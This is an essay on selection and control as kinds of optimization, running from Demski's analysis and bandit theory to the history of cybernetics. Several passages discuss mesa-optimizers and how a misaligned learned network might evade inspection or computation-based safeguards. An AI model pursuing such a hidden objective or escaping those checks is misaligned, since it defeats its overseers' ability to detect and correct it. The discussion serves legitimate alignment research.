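# Selection and Control as Two Kinds of Optimization

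## Trying many candidates and steering one path

Selection and control are two kinds of optimization, which is any process that pushes toward results ranking high by some standard. A selection process produces several candidates, scores them and keeps the better ones. A control process steers a single ongoing course of events, usually in response to what it senses. Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared the two under these names in *Selection vs Control* (2019). He defined neither formally and worked from examples. His prototype of selection is simulated annealing, an algorithm for finding good solutions among a huge number of possible ones, and his prototype of control is a heat-seeking missile.

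### Simulated annealing

Suppose a delivery driver has to visit 20 cities and wants a short route. Each ordering of the cities is a candidate, an option that the process can produce and score. The objective is the standard used to score candidates, which here is the length of the route. There are about 2.4 quintillion orderings, too many to score one by one.

Simulated annealing starts from an arbitrary route. It swaps two cities to make a new route and computes its length. If the new route is shorter, it replaces the old one. If it is longer, it may still replace the old one, with a probability that in the common version equals $e^{-d/T}$, where $d$ is the extra length and $T$ is a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 10 km, a route that is 10 km longer is accepted about 37% of the time. At 1 km, the same route is accepted about once in 22,000 tries. The algorithm lowers the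 temperature as it runs, so it accepts many longer routes at first and almost none by the end. It accepts longer routes early on because an algorithm that accepted only improvements could halt at a mediocre route that no single swap makes shorter.

The algorithm takes a table of distances and a cooling schedule, compares the lengths of routes, and returns one route. Nobody drives the thousands of bad routes it builds along the way. They only use computing time, which is why Demski describes selection as a process in which only the final output matters. He also points out that the process can construct any member of the set directly, and that the quality of a candidate does not depend on earlier choices. The current route does influence which one the algorithm tries next, but each route has the same length whenever the algorithm reaches it.

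### A heat-seeking missile

The missile has an infrared sensor and fins that steer it. Its trajectory is the sequence of states it actually passes through, from launch to impact or miss. It flies only once, so it cannot follow one path to the end, see the result, and then try another. Each turn also changes which later turns can still bring it to the target.

Demski supposed that guided missiles steer by explicit formulae and do not search, and added that he was not sure. For the standard method he was right. Fabian, Sumner and colleagues (2018), in *Interception by two predatory fly species is explained by a proportional navigation feedback controller*, describe proportional navigation as the basis of navigation in most modern missiles. It rests on a fact that sailors also use: if two objects are getting closer and the direction from one to the other stays constant, they are going to collide.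 The missile therefore only has to stop its line of sight to the target from rotating. The rule is

$$\dot{\gamma} = N\,\dot{\lambda}$$

where $\dot{\lambda}$ is the rate at which the line of sight rotates, $\dot{\gamma}$ is the rate at which the missile turns, and $N$ is a fixed number. With $N = 3$, a line of sight that drifts to the right at 2 degrees per second produces a right turn of 6 degrees per second. That turn alters the geometry, the sensor measures the new rate of drift, and the cycle repeats until the drift is gone or the flight is over.

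This rule takes a measured rate of rotation as input and produces a turn, implicitly comparing the rotation with zero. It doesn't use the distance to the target or consider alternative paths. Early Sidewinder missiles implemented it with very little machinery, none of which could have held a list of options. A voltage kept a spinning mirror pointed at the heat source, and the same voltage, amplified, moved the fins.

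Fabian and colleagues filmed two species of small predatory fly, 6 mm and 4 mm long, as they chased beads on a fishing line and other moving targets. They simulated three simple steering rules and compared each with the recorded flights. Only proportional navigation matched the timing and size of the turns, with $N$ near 3 for one species and near 1.5 for the other. The analysis left out attacks that the flies abandoned, over a third for each species, so it doesn't show how often the rule fails. But it does show that a fixed formula with a delay of 18 to 28 milliseconds can account for near-optimal interceptions without any comparison of possible flight paths.

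The missile and its target form a feedback system. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the online companion to a textbook on control, defines feedback as a connection between two or more systems in which each influences the other. The system is closed loop if the influence runs in a full cycle and open loop if something breaks the cycle. In practice, closed loop means choosing each action based on the measured state, and open loop means acting without measuring. An open-loop cruise control, for example, would set a car's throttle to whatever holds 100 km/h on a flat road and leave it there, so the car would slow down on the first hill. A closed-loop one measures the speed and opens the throttle when the speed drops.

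A policy is a rule that maps what a system has observed to its next action. A thermostat has a simple policy, which is to turn the heater on below 20 degrees and off above. Proportional navigation is also a policy. Some policies are much more elaborate and run a search before every action, as a chess program does before each move.

*Control vs Selection*, a later essay that borrows Demski's terms, offers two illustrations. Finding a target by selection is like having a device that can teleport you to any point in space and back, whereas the missile has to travel. Similarly, someone who compares several blueprints and builds only the best one is selecting, while someone who starts building and modifies the house along the way is controlling. The essay acknowledges that the blueprint example adds an assumption that selection happens in the mind or on paper. Demski's definition doesn't require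 this, and one of his examples is natural selection, which tests living organisms.

### How small a target

Demski's distinction grew out of an earlier attempt to measure optimization. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed asking how small a target a process hits within the space of possible outcomes. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, divide by the number of all possible outcomes, and take the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal:

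$$\text{optimization power} = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the one achieved}}$$

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) measures optimization in bits. For example, achieving the second-best of eight outcomes amounts to 2 bits, because a random pick would do at least that well one time in four.

This is easy to apply to the delivery route. The problem defines the set of possibilities as every ordering of the 20 cities. The set is explicit in the sense that the algorithm could construct and score any ordering on request, though it never constructs most of them. To measure how well the algorithm did, we can generate a million random routes and count how many are at least as short as its answer. If only one is, the algorithm achieved about 20 bits. The objective is also explicit, because a line of the program computes the route's length.

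The missile follows only one trajectory, so the alternatives are all counterfactual, and we have to choose which ones to count. Suppose that a missile with randomly twitching fins would hit the aircraft once in a thousand launches, and that one flying straight ahead would hit it once in eight. The real missile's hit is then worth about 10 bits against the first baseline and 3 bits against the second. Both baselines are reasonable descriptions of a missile without guidance, and nothing about the flight itself favours either one. These figures are invented, but real ones would raise the same difficulty.

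Yudkowsky's measure requires a baseline, which is a prior describing how likely each outcome would be without optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* also assumes a default distribution over outcomes. One commenter on the paper objected that finding the right default is "the entire problem", since the default already contains the answer to what makes a task easy or hard. The objection has some force against selection as well, because counting every route exactly once is a convention. But a selection process comes with a set of candidates and a way of generating them, which suggest a baseline, while nothing in a controller does.

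A controller's objective can also be in doubt. Aircraft drop burning flares to draw heat-seeking missiles away. A missile that follows a flare succeeds at reaching a strong source of heat but fails to destroy the aircraft. Neither goal appears in the steering rule. Demski concludes that an observer must either infer a controller's objective or choose one and measure relative to it, and that no single choice is correct. He calls the situation "fairly objective" for selection and "very subjective" for control, but still considers both to be meaningful kinds of optimization.

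### Neural networks, best-of-n and gradient descent

Most disputes about selection and control in machine learning concern neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, also called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. An image classifier takes the pixels of a photograph and outputs a label such as "cat". A language model takes text and outputs probabilities for what comes next, which can be used to write a reply.

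Best-of-n is about the simplest way to apply selection to such a model. It draws $n$ independent replies to the same prompt, scores each one, and returns the highest-scoring one. The scorer is often a second network trained to predict which replies people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the method as a search for a high-reward output and notes that it needs no extra training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the arithmetic for a scorer that never errs. If a model solves a problem on 30% of tries, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 97%. Ten more tries take as much compute as the first ten but raise the chance only to 99.9%.

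Engineers train neural networks with gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that most reduces the model's error. For example, a model might have one parameter $w$ and an error of $(w-3)^2$. At $w = 0$ the slope of the error is $-6$, so the error falls as $w$ rises. With a step size of 0.1, the algorithm moves $w$ to 0.6, where the slope is $-4.8$, then to 1.08, and so on toward 3. A large network is trained with the same kind of step, but has billions of parameters.

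*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n can only return something the unchanged model produced. Gradient descent, by contrast, changes what the model produces. It is also much harder to match to one of Demski's prototypes. It corrects a single model step by step, rather like the missile, but the intermediate models are usually not used and the developers care about the final network, as with the delivery route.

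### Why Demski drew the line

Demski wrote his post in response to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues. They asked when training might produce a network that is itself an optimizer, which they called a mesa-optimizer. They defined an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Their example of a non-optimizer is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably but runs no optimization algorithm. Its designer did the optimizing earlier, by comparing possible designs.

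Demski did not object to the rule excluding bottle caps, but he did object that it also excludes thermostats, plants and guided missiles that steer by formula. A plant achieves complicated goals in complicated surroundings, even though no target appears to be written down inside it. He thought a system could become agent-like well before it contained a search, and that such a system might be badly misaligned, pushing powerfully toward something its makers did not want.

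Hubinger and colleagues chose the 2019 definition deliberately and acknowledged its weak point. They worried about strong optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective, and they assumed that search provides enough structure to expect it. In a footnote, they said it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. Evan Hubinger later told the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define" and that the paper had defined it in a very mechanistic way. The two sides were therefore closer than their definitions suggest, as Demski did not claim that his was the one true distinction, only that the excluded cases deserved study.

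He had two further reasons. One came from his work on embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they act on. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, observe that such an agent must optimize an environment that is not a function. Simulated annealing relies on being able to evaluate a function on any input, as often as needed, but an agent inside the world can't evaluate the world this way. The other reason was that Demski kept seeing people judge algorithms by the wrong standard. A method that generates nine terrible routes and one excellent one is good for selection, because the terrible routes can be discarded, but it would be dangerous for piloting a vehicle.

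Demski ended the post "probably still somewhat confused" about selection and control, and three questions remain open. The first is how the two relate when one system contains both, like the chess program that plays a single game but searches before each move. The second is whether either reduces to the other, so that feedback is a kind of search or search is a kind of steering. The third is which of them trained neural networks carry out. If a network can pursue a goal effectively by control alone, an inspection that looks only for an internal search could miss this.

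## Which features separate selection from control

We need a test for recognising selection, whether inside a network or anywhere else. Demski's two prototypes, simulated annealing and the heat-seeking missile, don't provide one because they differ in half a dozen ways, any of which could be the one that matters. Demski tried several of these differences in *Selection vs Control* and was satisfied with none, including the one he liked best. Other writers have since proposed replacements.

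### The cost of scoring an option

Perhaps a process is selection when it can accurately score any option before committing to it, and control when its full outcome becomes clear only after it is too late to change. By this test, simulated annealing is selection and the missile is control.

Demski supports this criterion with a thought experiment that varies the resources needed to score an option. If scoring takes no resources, a process can score every option and return the best. As scoring takes more resources, the process can score fewer options and has to select more carefully which ones to try. If scoring takes infinite resources, the process can't score anything, so it has to use whatever information is available about the objective to produce a single good option. A controller is in this position, though one commenter thought Demski had it backwards, since people resort to search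 before they understand the control problem.

A chess program's search for a move is enough to show that accuracy can't define selection. The search is clearly selection, but a move's true value depends on every continuation to the end of the game, so the program looks some way ahead and estimates how good the resulting positions are. Demski also counts the usual form of gradient descent as selection, although it estimates the model's error from a small random sample of the data. For control, he gives the example of a thermostat with a perfect thermometer, which is as much a controller as one with a poor thermometer. This example is weaker, because knowing the present temperature exactly doesn't provide a score for each possible heating schedule. The amount of resources selection requires is a better criterion, but mainly for explaining when selection is practical for people.

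### Whether earlier choices change later ones

A second proposal is that in selection, the options and their scores stay the same no matter what the process has already tried. The lengths of the delivery routes, for example, don't change. In chess, however, a pawn can't move back, and each move changes the value of later ones.

Simulated annealing looks like a problem for this proposal, because it only considers routes one swap away from its current one. Demski answers that the other routes remain available, and the algorithm only tries a short list of them to save computation. He sees the choice of what to try next as a small control problem inside the search, because each trial uses computing time that can't be recovered.

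The harder case is the multi-armed bandit. A player faces several slot machines, or arms, each with a fixed but unknown average payout, and chooses which one to pull in each round. Past pulls don't change an arm's average payout, so the bandit passes the test for selection. Demski still considers it a control problem because the player keeps the result of every pull. Trying an unfamiliar arm may cost money, but sticking with a familiar one may mean never finding a better one.

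### Whether every step counts

This led Demski to the criterion he thought best, which is that selection is offline and control is online. Only the end result matters in offline optimization, while each outcome matters as it happens in online optimization. Developers are happy to run gradient descent for millions of steps before a network does anything useful. They would hesitate to run it on a live website, because training can make performance much worse for a while before improving it.

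Bandit theory makes the contrast exact. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, compared two ways of scoring the same player. Let $\mu^*$ be the average payout of the best arm, $I_t$ the arm that the player pulls in round $t$, and $J_n$ the arm that the player recommends after $n$ rounds. Then

$$R_n=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\mu^*-\mu_{I_t}\right) \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_n=\mu^*-\mu_{J_n}$$

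are the cumulative regret, which charges for every pull, and the simple regret, which charges only for the final recommendation.

Suppose three arms pay out one dollar with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. A player who pulls each arm ten times and then recommends the best one has a cumulative regret of 9 and a simple regret of zero. Another player who pulls the second arm all thirty times and recommends it has a cumulative regret of only 3 but a simple regret of 0.1, because this player never learned that a better arm existed.

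Bubeck and colleagues proved that the two goals conflict in general. Take at least three arms that pay either 0 or 1, with different averages, none of them equal to 1. If a strategy guarantees a cumulative regret of at most some constant times $\varepsilon(n)$, then for some ordering of the arms its expected simple regret satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,r_n \ \geq\ \frac{\Delta}{2}\,e^{-D\,\varepsilon(n)}$$

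where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best arm and the runner-up, and $D$ is a constant that depends on the arms. The best possible cumulative regret grows like $\ln n$. With $\varepsilon(n)=\ln n$, the right-hand side shrinks only as a power of $n$, whereas simply pulling every arm equally often makes the simple regret shrink exponentially. The reason is that a player who avoids losses pulls unpromising arms only about $\ln n$ times. After so few pulls there is a fair chance that the best arm and the worst have both paid nothing so far, and then the player can't tell them apart.

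The conflict between low cumulative regret and a good final recommendation appears in the long run. With a small or moderate number of rounds, Bubeck and colleagues found that strategies designed for low cumulative regret can also give the better final recommendation. Still, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) stresses that the two problems call for different algorithms. It describes one for the final-recommendation problem, Successive Rejects, which works in phases and drops the worst-looking arm after each phase until one is left. This is a very pure case of selection. *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (2025) notes that algorithms for simple regret can explore as much as possible, since trying a bad arm does no harm unless it is the final choice.

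The difference can be greater when the learner also chooses the situations in which it acts. *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (2026) points out that this choice becomes trivial if every step counts. If a school lets a tutor choose the pupil and grades every lesson, the tutor may teach the same easy pupil all year. The tutor has a reason to seek out difficult pupils if the school grades only what the tutor can do at the end.

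Bubeck and colleagues use medicines and face creams as examples. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every choice counts because each patient who gets the wrong treatment suffers for it. A cosmetics company can try several formulas, measure how well each moisturises the skin, and sell only the best one, without caring how the rejected creams performed. Both problems have the same mathematical set-up, with unknown averages, noisy results and a decision about what to try next, and they differ only in what people count as a loss. The offline/online criterion therefore describes the stakes of a problem, and an observer who saw only the sequence of trials could not always tell which problem they were meant to solve.

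### Natural selection

Demski gave a counterexample to his favourite criterion when he considered natural selection, which he called "obviously a selection process" although it looks more online than offline. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, Darwin's process requires variation among organisms, some of it heritable, and a struggle for existence that favours the variations that help their bearers survive and reproduce. This struggle never produces a final answer and stops, and a species that does badly for long enough goes extinct.

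One commenter found that natural selection has only one of the four features Demski listed for selection. That feature is direct feedback, which organisms get by surviving and reproducing or failing to. But evolution can't construct arbitrary genomes, because it only modifies existing ones. A genome's quality depends on earlier choices, because other evolved organisms make up much of its environment. Evolution also has no final output, only the organisms alive at the moment. A second commenter called even the feedback far from perfect and concluded that natural selection has most of the characteristics of control.

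I would still class natural selection as selection rather than control, because it works on a population and a guided missile has nothing like one. Many variants exist at any time, and those that reproduce better leave more copies, which is all the plain definition of selection requires. Natural selection lacks the conveniences of selection on a computer, where trials take little effort and a failed candidate has no lasting effects.

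### Options in a model or in the world

*Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (John Wentworth, 2021) proposes replacing Demski's distinction with one between optimizing over things in a model (the map) and optimizing over things in the world (the territory). A route planner or a person making a plan optimizes over the map, while a thermostat, a missile or water running downhill optimizes over the territory.

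In his example, we have a pile of rocks and want the heaviest one that weighs no more than a reference weight. With an old-fashioned balance, we compare each rock with the reference and throw it away if it is heavier. Otherwise we compare it with the best rock so far and keep the heavier of the two. If the reference weighs 500 g and the rocks weigh 430, 520, 480 and 470 g, we keep the first, throw away the second, replace the first with the third, and reject the fourth. We end up with the right rock without learning what any of them weighs. Alternatively, we could weigh every rock on a scale, enter the numbers in a spreadsheet, run the same algorithm there, and go back to the pile to fetch the winner.

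The spreadsheet method has more ways to go wrong. The scale may drift, someone may mistype a number, or we may pick up the wrong rock at the end. The balance method needs only a working balance, and Wentworth adds that many feedback controllers also work well with a slightly wrong model of the system. But we can fill in the spreadsheet before we have the reference weight, or even before we know what the task is, and later use it to find the heaviest rock, or several rocks that add up to 10 kg. Wentworth calls such a map a capital investment, like a street map that isn't worth making for one trip but is worth making for thousands.

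A map can be worth making even when the only tool is a balance. Commenters pointed out that sorting 1,000 rocks takes only about 10,000 weighings, after which we can place any new reference weight with about ten more. Wentworth had thought that making the map would mean comparing every pair, which takes about 500,000. Adam Shimi, who also reviewed Demski's post, raised the more basic difficulty that whoever makes the map has to guess what kind of question is coming. For example, a list of weights doesn't help if the task turns out to be finding the most beautiful rock.

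Wentworth's main argument for his replacement is that unrealised alternatives exist only in models, so only a model can have an objectively defined set of options. Even the set of all possible DNA sequences seems a natural search space for evolution, but evolution barely samples it. His distinction groups natural selection with the missile. But it also groups his own rock-picker with the missile, although the rock-picker examines candidates one at a time and keeps the best, using a balance and no model. The cosmetics company also selects in the world. A missile could carry a model of its target's motion and still steer by formula, without comparing any options. Since a system can select without a model or control with one, neither distinction can replace the other.

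Many systems mix map and territory, but the two still differ, because deleting a row of a spreadsheet doesn't move the rock it describes. Several readers doubted that the line is sharp. One argued that both methods just pass information from one form to another, from balance to brain or from scale to spreadsheet, and differ only in degree. Another was "not convinced there's an actual distinction", since a map is itself a physical object and the only question is where the information is stored. A third gave the example of walking to a destination while checking both a phone and the street.

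David Manheim, who has written on how optimization goes wrong, replied that Wentworth had left out the resources and risks involved in each trial. He observed that most optimization goes back and forth between the model and the world. An engineer might test 10,000 wing shapes in a simulation, 20 in a wind tunnel and one on an aircraft. All three stages compare designs or check one, but a bad design wastes a second of computing time in the simulation and could kill a pilot on the aircraft. Much of what seems to depend on map and territory may instead depend on these resources and risks, since trials in a model usually take fewer resources and are safer.

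### Inside the system or outside it

Hubinger and colleagues classed a system as an optimizer by its internal structure, whatever its behaviour. Demski noticed that his own two terms differ in this respect. Selection describes what happens inside a process, where there are options, trials and some kind of evaluation, while control describes what a system achieves, whatever happens inside it. Joar Skalse, a co-author of the 2019 paper, similarly distinguished in *Two senses of “optimizer”* between a system that solves a computational optimization problem and one that optimizes its environment. On this reading a system can easily be both, as a chess program is.

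Shimi preferred to do without Demski's notion of control. He distinguished internal optimization, which is search, from external optimization, in which a system reliably moves toward a small set of target states from many starting points. He considered internal optimization a special case of external optimization. Wentworth corrected him, pointing out that a search takes place within a model and may optimize nothing in the world if the model is wrong. For example, a route planner with an old map can find the best route on that map even if the route crosses a bridge that has since collapsed.

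Shimi replied that the claim still holds if we draw the boundary around the computer, whose internal state moves reliably toward a solution. Wentworth accepted this but gave another counterexample, an optimizer that doesn't proceed by repeated steps. To minimise $(w-3)^2$, a program can take the derivative, $2(w-3)$, set it to zero and solve to get $w=3$. The program neither compares candidates nor steers toward the answer by measuring and correcting.

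Another test uses only a system's outward behavior. One answer in *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* (2026) is that a system is more optimizer-like the more successfully it reaches a target from any starting point and past any obstacle. This helps with the bottle cap, which a commenter on Demski's post called arguably a controller because it pushes back in proportion to the pressure inside the bottle until it breaks. But a cap loosened by half a turn stays loose, whereas a thermostat runs the heater for longer when someone opens a window. A potted plant turned away from the light bends back as it grows, and it can cope with many more kinds of disturbance than a thermostat.

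The outward test gives degrees of optimization but can't separate selection from control. Two chess programs that always make the same moves get the same result, even if one searches and the other looks up stored answers. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a related doubt about behavioural tests, arguing that they indicate only how well a formal model fits the system.

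Demski's last suggestion was that selection and control might be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object. We can look at a selection process from outside and ask how well its one output does in the world, as engineers do when they test a trained network on new data. We can also look at a controller from inside and try to identify beliefs, goals and plans. Eliezer Yudkowsky's entry *Optimization* (2026) similarly begins by calling optimization "a viewpoint we take on a process", useful when assuming a target makes the outcome easy to predict. For example, it is easier to predict that a strong chess program will win than to predict its moves. But the entry also says that an optimization process searches for actions and plans, which is a claim about mechanism. Whether a process searches doesn't depend on the viewpoint we take. Someone may describe a missile as choosing among flight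 paths, but the early Sidewinder had no part that could compare two of them.

### Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Vladimir Mikulik, another co-author of the 2019 paper, liked the idea of two analyses and explained in a comment on *Selection vs Control* why he and his colleagues had concentrated on selection. His intuition was that selectors behave more coherently in unfamiliar situations. A selector works by picking outputs that score well on its objective, so it still does this when given a very different input, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working altogether. If he is right, a misaligned selector is more worrying than a misaligned controller because it would keep competently pursuing the wrong objective.

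Mikulik had "fairly low confidence" in the argument. He thought a system could plausibly behave coherently across a wide range of situations without any selection, and that behaviour is what causes harm. He and his co-authors had looked for a working distinction based on behaviour alone but had not found one. Demski agreed that the argument was weak. He gave the example of a controller like his missile, which has a model of the world and a represented objective but doesn't search. Such a controller might be simple, and a safeguard that penalised heavy computation wouldn't eliminate it, because it does no searching. Mikulik doubted that formulas would be enough for harder tasks, such as guiding a missile that has to choose its own target and evade countermeasures.

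Raymond Douglas made a claim close to Mikulik's in *Optimisation* (2026), though his terms can mislead. He uses "predictive" for optimizers guided by predictions of what will achieve an outcome, and "selective" for optimization in which an outside process, such as evolution, shapes a system's behaviour. He argues that predictive optimizers keep achieving their goals in new circumstances, as far as their model of the world allows, while the products of selection often don't. Evolution shaped human drives for reproduction, for example, but people use contraceptives. A hacker breaking into a secure system can work out a new approach when the first one fails, whereas bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic only because resistant variants survive. Douglas acknowledges that the division isn't clean, and commenters called it fuzzy.

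The clause about the model matters because a search with a wrong model can fail as thoroughly as a rigid rule. Simple controllers can also transfer surprisingly well. In his reply to *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, Shimi cited the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that a thermostat can work in another room, or regulate the water level in a tub or the speed of a car, if someone connects it accordingly. It can do this because its rule depends on few details of its situation. Mikulik's argument is more plausible for controllers whose rules depend on many details of familiar situations, but nobody in the exchange tested it on either kind of controller.

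### Which criteria hold up

| Case | Compares several candidates? | Earlier choices leave options unchanged? | Only the final result counts? | Where the options are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | yes | yes | yes | model |
| Chess program choosing a move | yes | yes | yes | model |
| Testing face creams | yes | yes | yes | world |
| Testing treatments on the severely ill | yes | yes | no | world |
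| Natural selection | yes | no | no | world |
| Thermostat or plant | no | no | no | world |
| Solving for zero slope | no | does not apply | yes | model |

The best test for selection is whether a system compares candidates. This test is about mechanism, and it groups natural selection with simulated annealing. For control, the best test is whether a system keeps correcting one course of events when something disturbs it, which includes the thermostat and the plant but excludes the bottle cap. A chess program can pass both tests because they concern different properties. We can't classify a system by whether every step counts or by how many resources a trial takes, but the first helps us decide which algorithm suits a problem, and the second often explains why people choose one kind over the other.

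Some cases are hard to classify. A doctor running a trial on severely ill patients compares several treatments while also trying to steer the patients' health, so whether we call this selection or control depends on which part we describe. Finding an optimum by solving for zero slope is optimization but neither selection nor control. A trained neural network is hard to classify for a more practical reason. We can watch it recover from disturbances, but to find out whether it compares candidates we have to understand its internal computations, and its neurons, as one of Demski's commenters remarked, aren't labeled.

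## How search research and feedback engineering grew apart

Long before Demski compared selection and control, separate groups of researchers had modeled intelligence on one or the other. In the 1940s, a group around the mathematician Norbert Wiener modeled it on feedback. In the 1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon modeled it on search, and their approach soon dominated the new field of artificial intelligence.

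### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purpose as action that reduces the gap between the present state and a goal.

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defined behaviour as teleological, or directed at an end, if negative feedback controls it, meaning that the system's distance from its goal determines what it does next. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock doesn't, because its orderly movement isn't heading for any final condition. Some feedback systems also predict. A cat runs toward where the mouse will be, while an amoeba only follows whatever attracts it. The definition doesn't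 require the cat to compare several routes.

Rosenblueth and his co-authors compared a machine that corrects too strongly with a patient who has a damaged cerebellum. The machine overshoots its target, overshoots further on the way back, and ends up swinging wildly. When the patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth. From this analogy, which they did not test, they suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to regulate feedback in purposeful movement. They also deliberately ignored a system's internal structure, so their definition, like any test based only on outward behavior, can't distinguish control from search.

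Wiener named the field in *Cybernetics* (1948). The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled that its meetings began chiefly because Wiener and his friends had applied feedback to goal-directed activity of every kind, "from steam engines to human societies". William Powers later based a theory of psychology, perceptual control theory, on feedback.

### Ashby's homeostat

Feedback works only if someone has connected it correctly. If an engineer wires an aircraft's ailerons to the autopilot in reverse, the autopilot amplifies a small roll until the aircraft crashes. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wanted to know how an animal's nervous system could get its own connections right, and in the late 1940s he built a machine, the homeostat, to demonstrate an answer.

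The homeostat had four units, each with a magnet that could swing to either side. Each unit sent the other three a current proportional to its magnet's distance from the centre, and the currents it received pushed its own magnet. Settings on each connection fixed the strength and direction of the push. Some combinations of settings returned displaced magnets to the centre, while others amplified each movement so that the magnets swung away faster and faster.

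Ashby then let the machine change its own settings. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and a rotary switch moved to its next position. Each position set new values, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. If the magnet was still too far out two or three seconds later, the switch moved again. Once the magnet came back, the relay opened and the switch stayed where it was. Four switches with 25 positions each gave 390,625 combinations.

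In one demonstration with a single unit, Ashby reversed a connection so that the feedback drove the magnet outward. The first new setting the unit tried happened to restore stability. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked. A homeostat connected to the ailerons in reverse would likewise make the roll worse at first, but then change its wiring until the aircraft levelled out.

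The homeostat contains both kinds of optimization. The magnets and currents form a controller, and the switches select among controllers. The selection is crude because the machine keeps the first candidate that stays within a fixed limit, rather than looking for the best. It also tests its candidates in the world, where a bad one does damage before the switch replaces it.

Ashby acknowledged the machine's limits. It had no memory, so adapting to a second environment usually destroyed its adaptation to the first. Random trials also take hopelessly long when one setting must work in many environments. If each setting has a one-in-ten chance of working in any given environment, finding one that works in twenty unrelated environments takes about $10^{20}$ tries, or about three billion centuries at ten tries a second. The homeostat does better on small problems. Battle's *A Mobile Homeostat with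 Three Degrees of Freedom* reports simulations in which a homeostat steers a robot to keep it near a light.

### Amplifying selection

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, measured selection in bits, much as Yudkowsky later measured optimization. Picking one card from a pack of 52 takes about 5.7 bits. If one person selects 2 bits' worth and another 3, they are still 0.7 bits short of a single card. Designing a machine is also selection, since the designer picks one of the machines that the same parts could make. But the finished machine can make selections of its own, and Ashby saw no reason why these should be limited by the designer's ability. He compared the designer to a crane driver, who can lift a locomotive by moving a lever because coal supplies the energy.

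Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* describes the aim of amplifying intelligence as increasing "the power of appropriate selection" beyond the intelligence of whoever controls the process. A chess computer that generates alternatives and records which ones succeed may eventually beat its programmer, whereas one that relies on the programmer's list of good moves will play no better than the programmer.

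Such a machine needs many candidates, and Ashby thought randomness could provide them. TIME's *Science* quoted his remark that "any random sequence, if long enough, will contain all the answers." It will also contain far more wrong answers, so the machine's usefulness depends on how quickly it can reject them.

Ashby's solution was to reject possibilities in groups. He imagined looking for one particular atom among the roughly $10^{73}$ in the visible universe. Checking a million atoms a second would take about $3\times10^{59}$ years. Asking which half of the universe contains the atom, then which half of that half, and so on, would take just over four minutes at one question a second. This method only works if something can answer questions about whole groups. Ashby pointed out that this is possible when a machine consists of parts that we can adjust separately. He considered such machines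 very common, but he didn't show that hard intellectual problems can be divided in the same way.

### Problem solving as search

Newell and Simon, working with the programmer Cliff Shaw, approached the same difficulty by working backward. Their Logic Theorist of 1956 proved theorems in logic by looking for statements that would imply the theorem, then for statements that would imply those, until it reached an axiom or a known theorem. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics.

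They designed their next program, the General Problem Solver, to handle many kinds of problem. It compared the current situation with the goal, picked a difference, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If the operation wasn't possible yet, the program set a subgoal of making it possible. The difference plays much the same part as the error in a feedback controller, but the program worked on descriptions inside a computer and could back out of a dead end.

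Simon came to see problem solving in general as a search through a space of states. Suppose we have a 5-litre jug and a 3-litre jug and want exactly 4 litres. A state is the amount of water in each jug, and the operations are filling a jug, emptying it, and pouring one into the other. Starting with both jugs empty, we can go through (5, 0), (2, 3), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (5, 2) to (4, 3). A solution is a path from the starting state to any state that meets the goal.

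Larger problems have too many paths to try every one. With ten possible moves at each of eight steps, there are 100 million sequences. A heuristic, or rule of thumb, that leaves two promising moves at each step reduces this to 256, but it may discard the right sequence. Chess programs also use a safer shortcut, which John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, explained in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007). If a move lets the opponent capture your queen, you needn't examine the opponent's other replies, because you already know not to make that move.

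In their Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon (1976) described the basic task as generating possible solutions until one passes a test. The homeostat does this too, but it picks each new setting at random, whereas Newell and Simon thought intelligence lay in "making wise choices of what to do next".

### The name "artificial intelligence"

McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. About thirty years later, in a review of the book *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that one reason was "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". He had thought cybernetics' focus on analog feedback was misguided, and he wanted to avoid either accepting Wiener as a guru or arguing with him.

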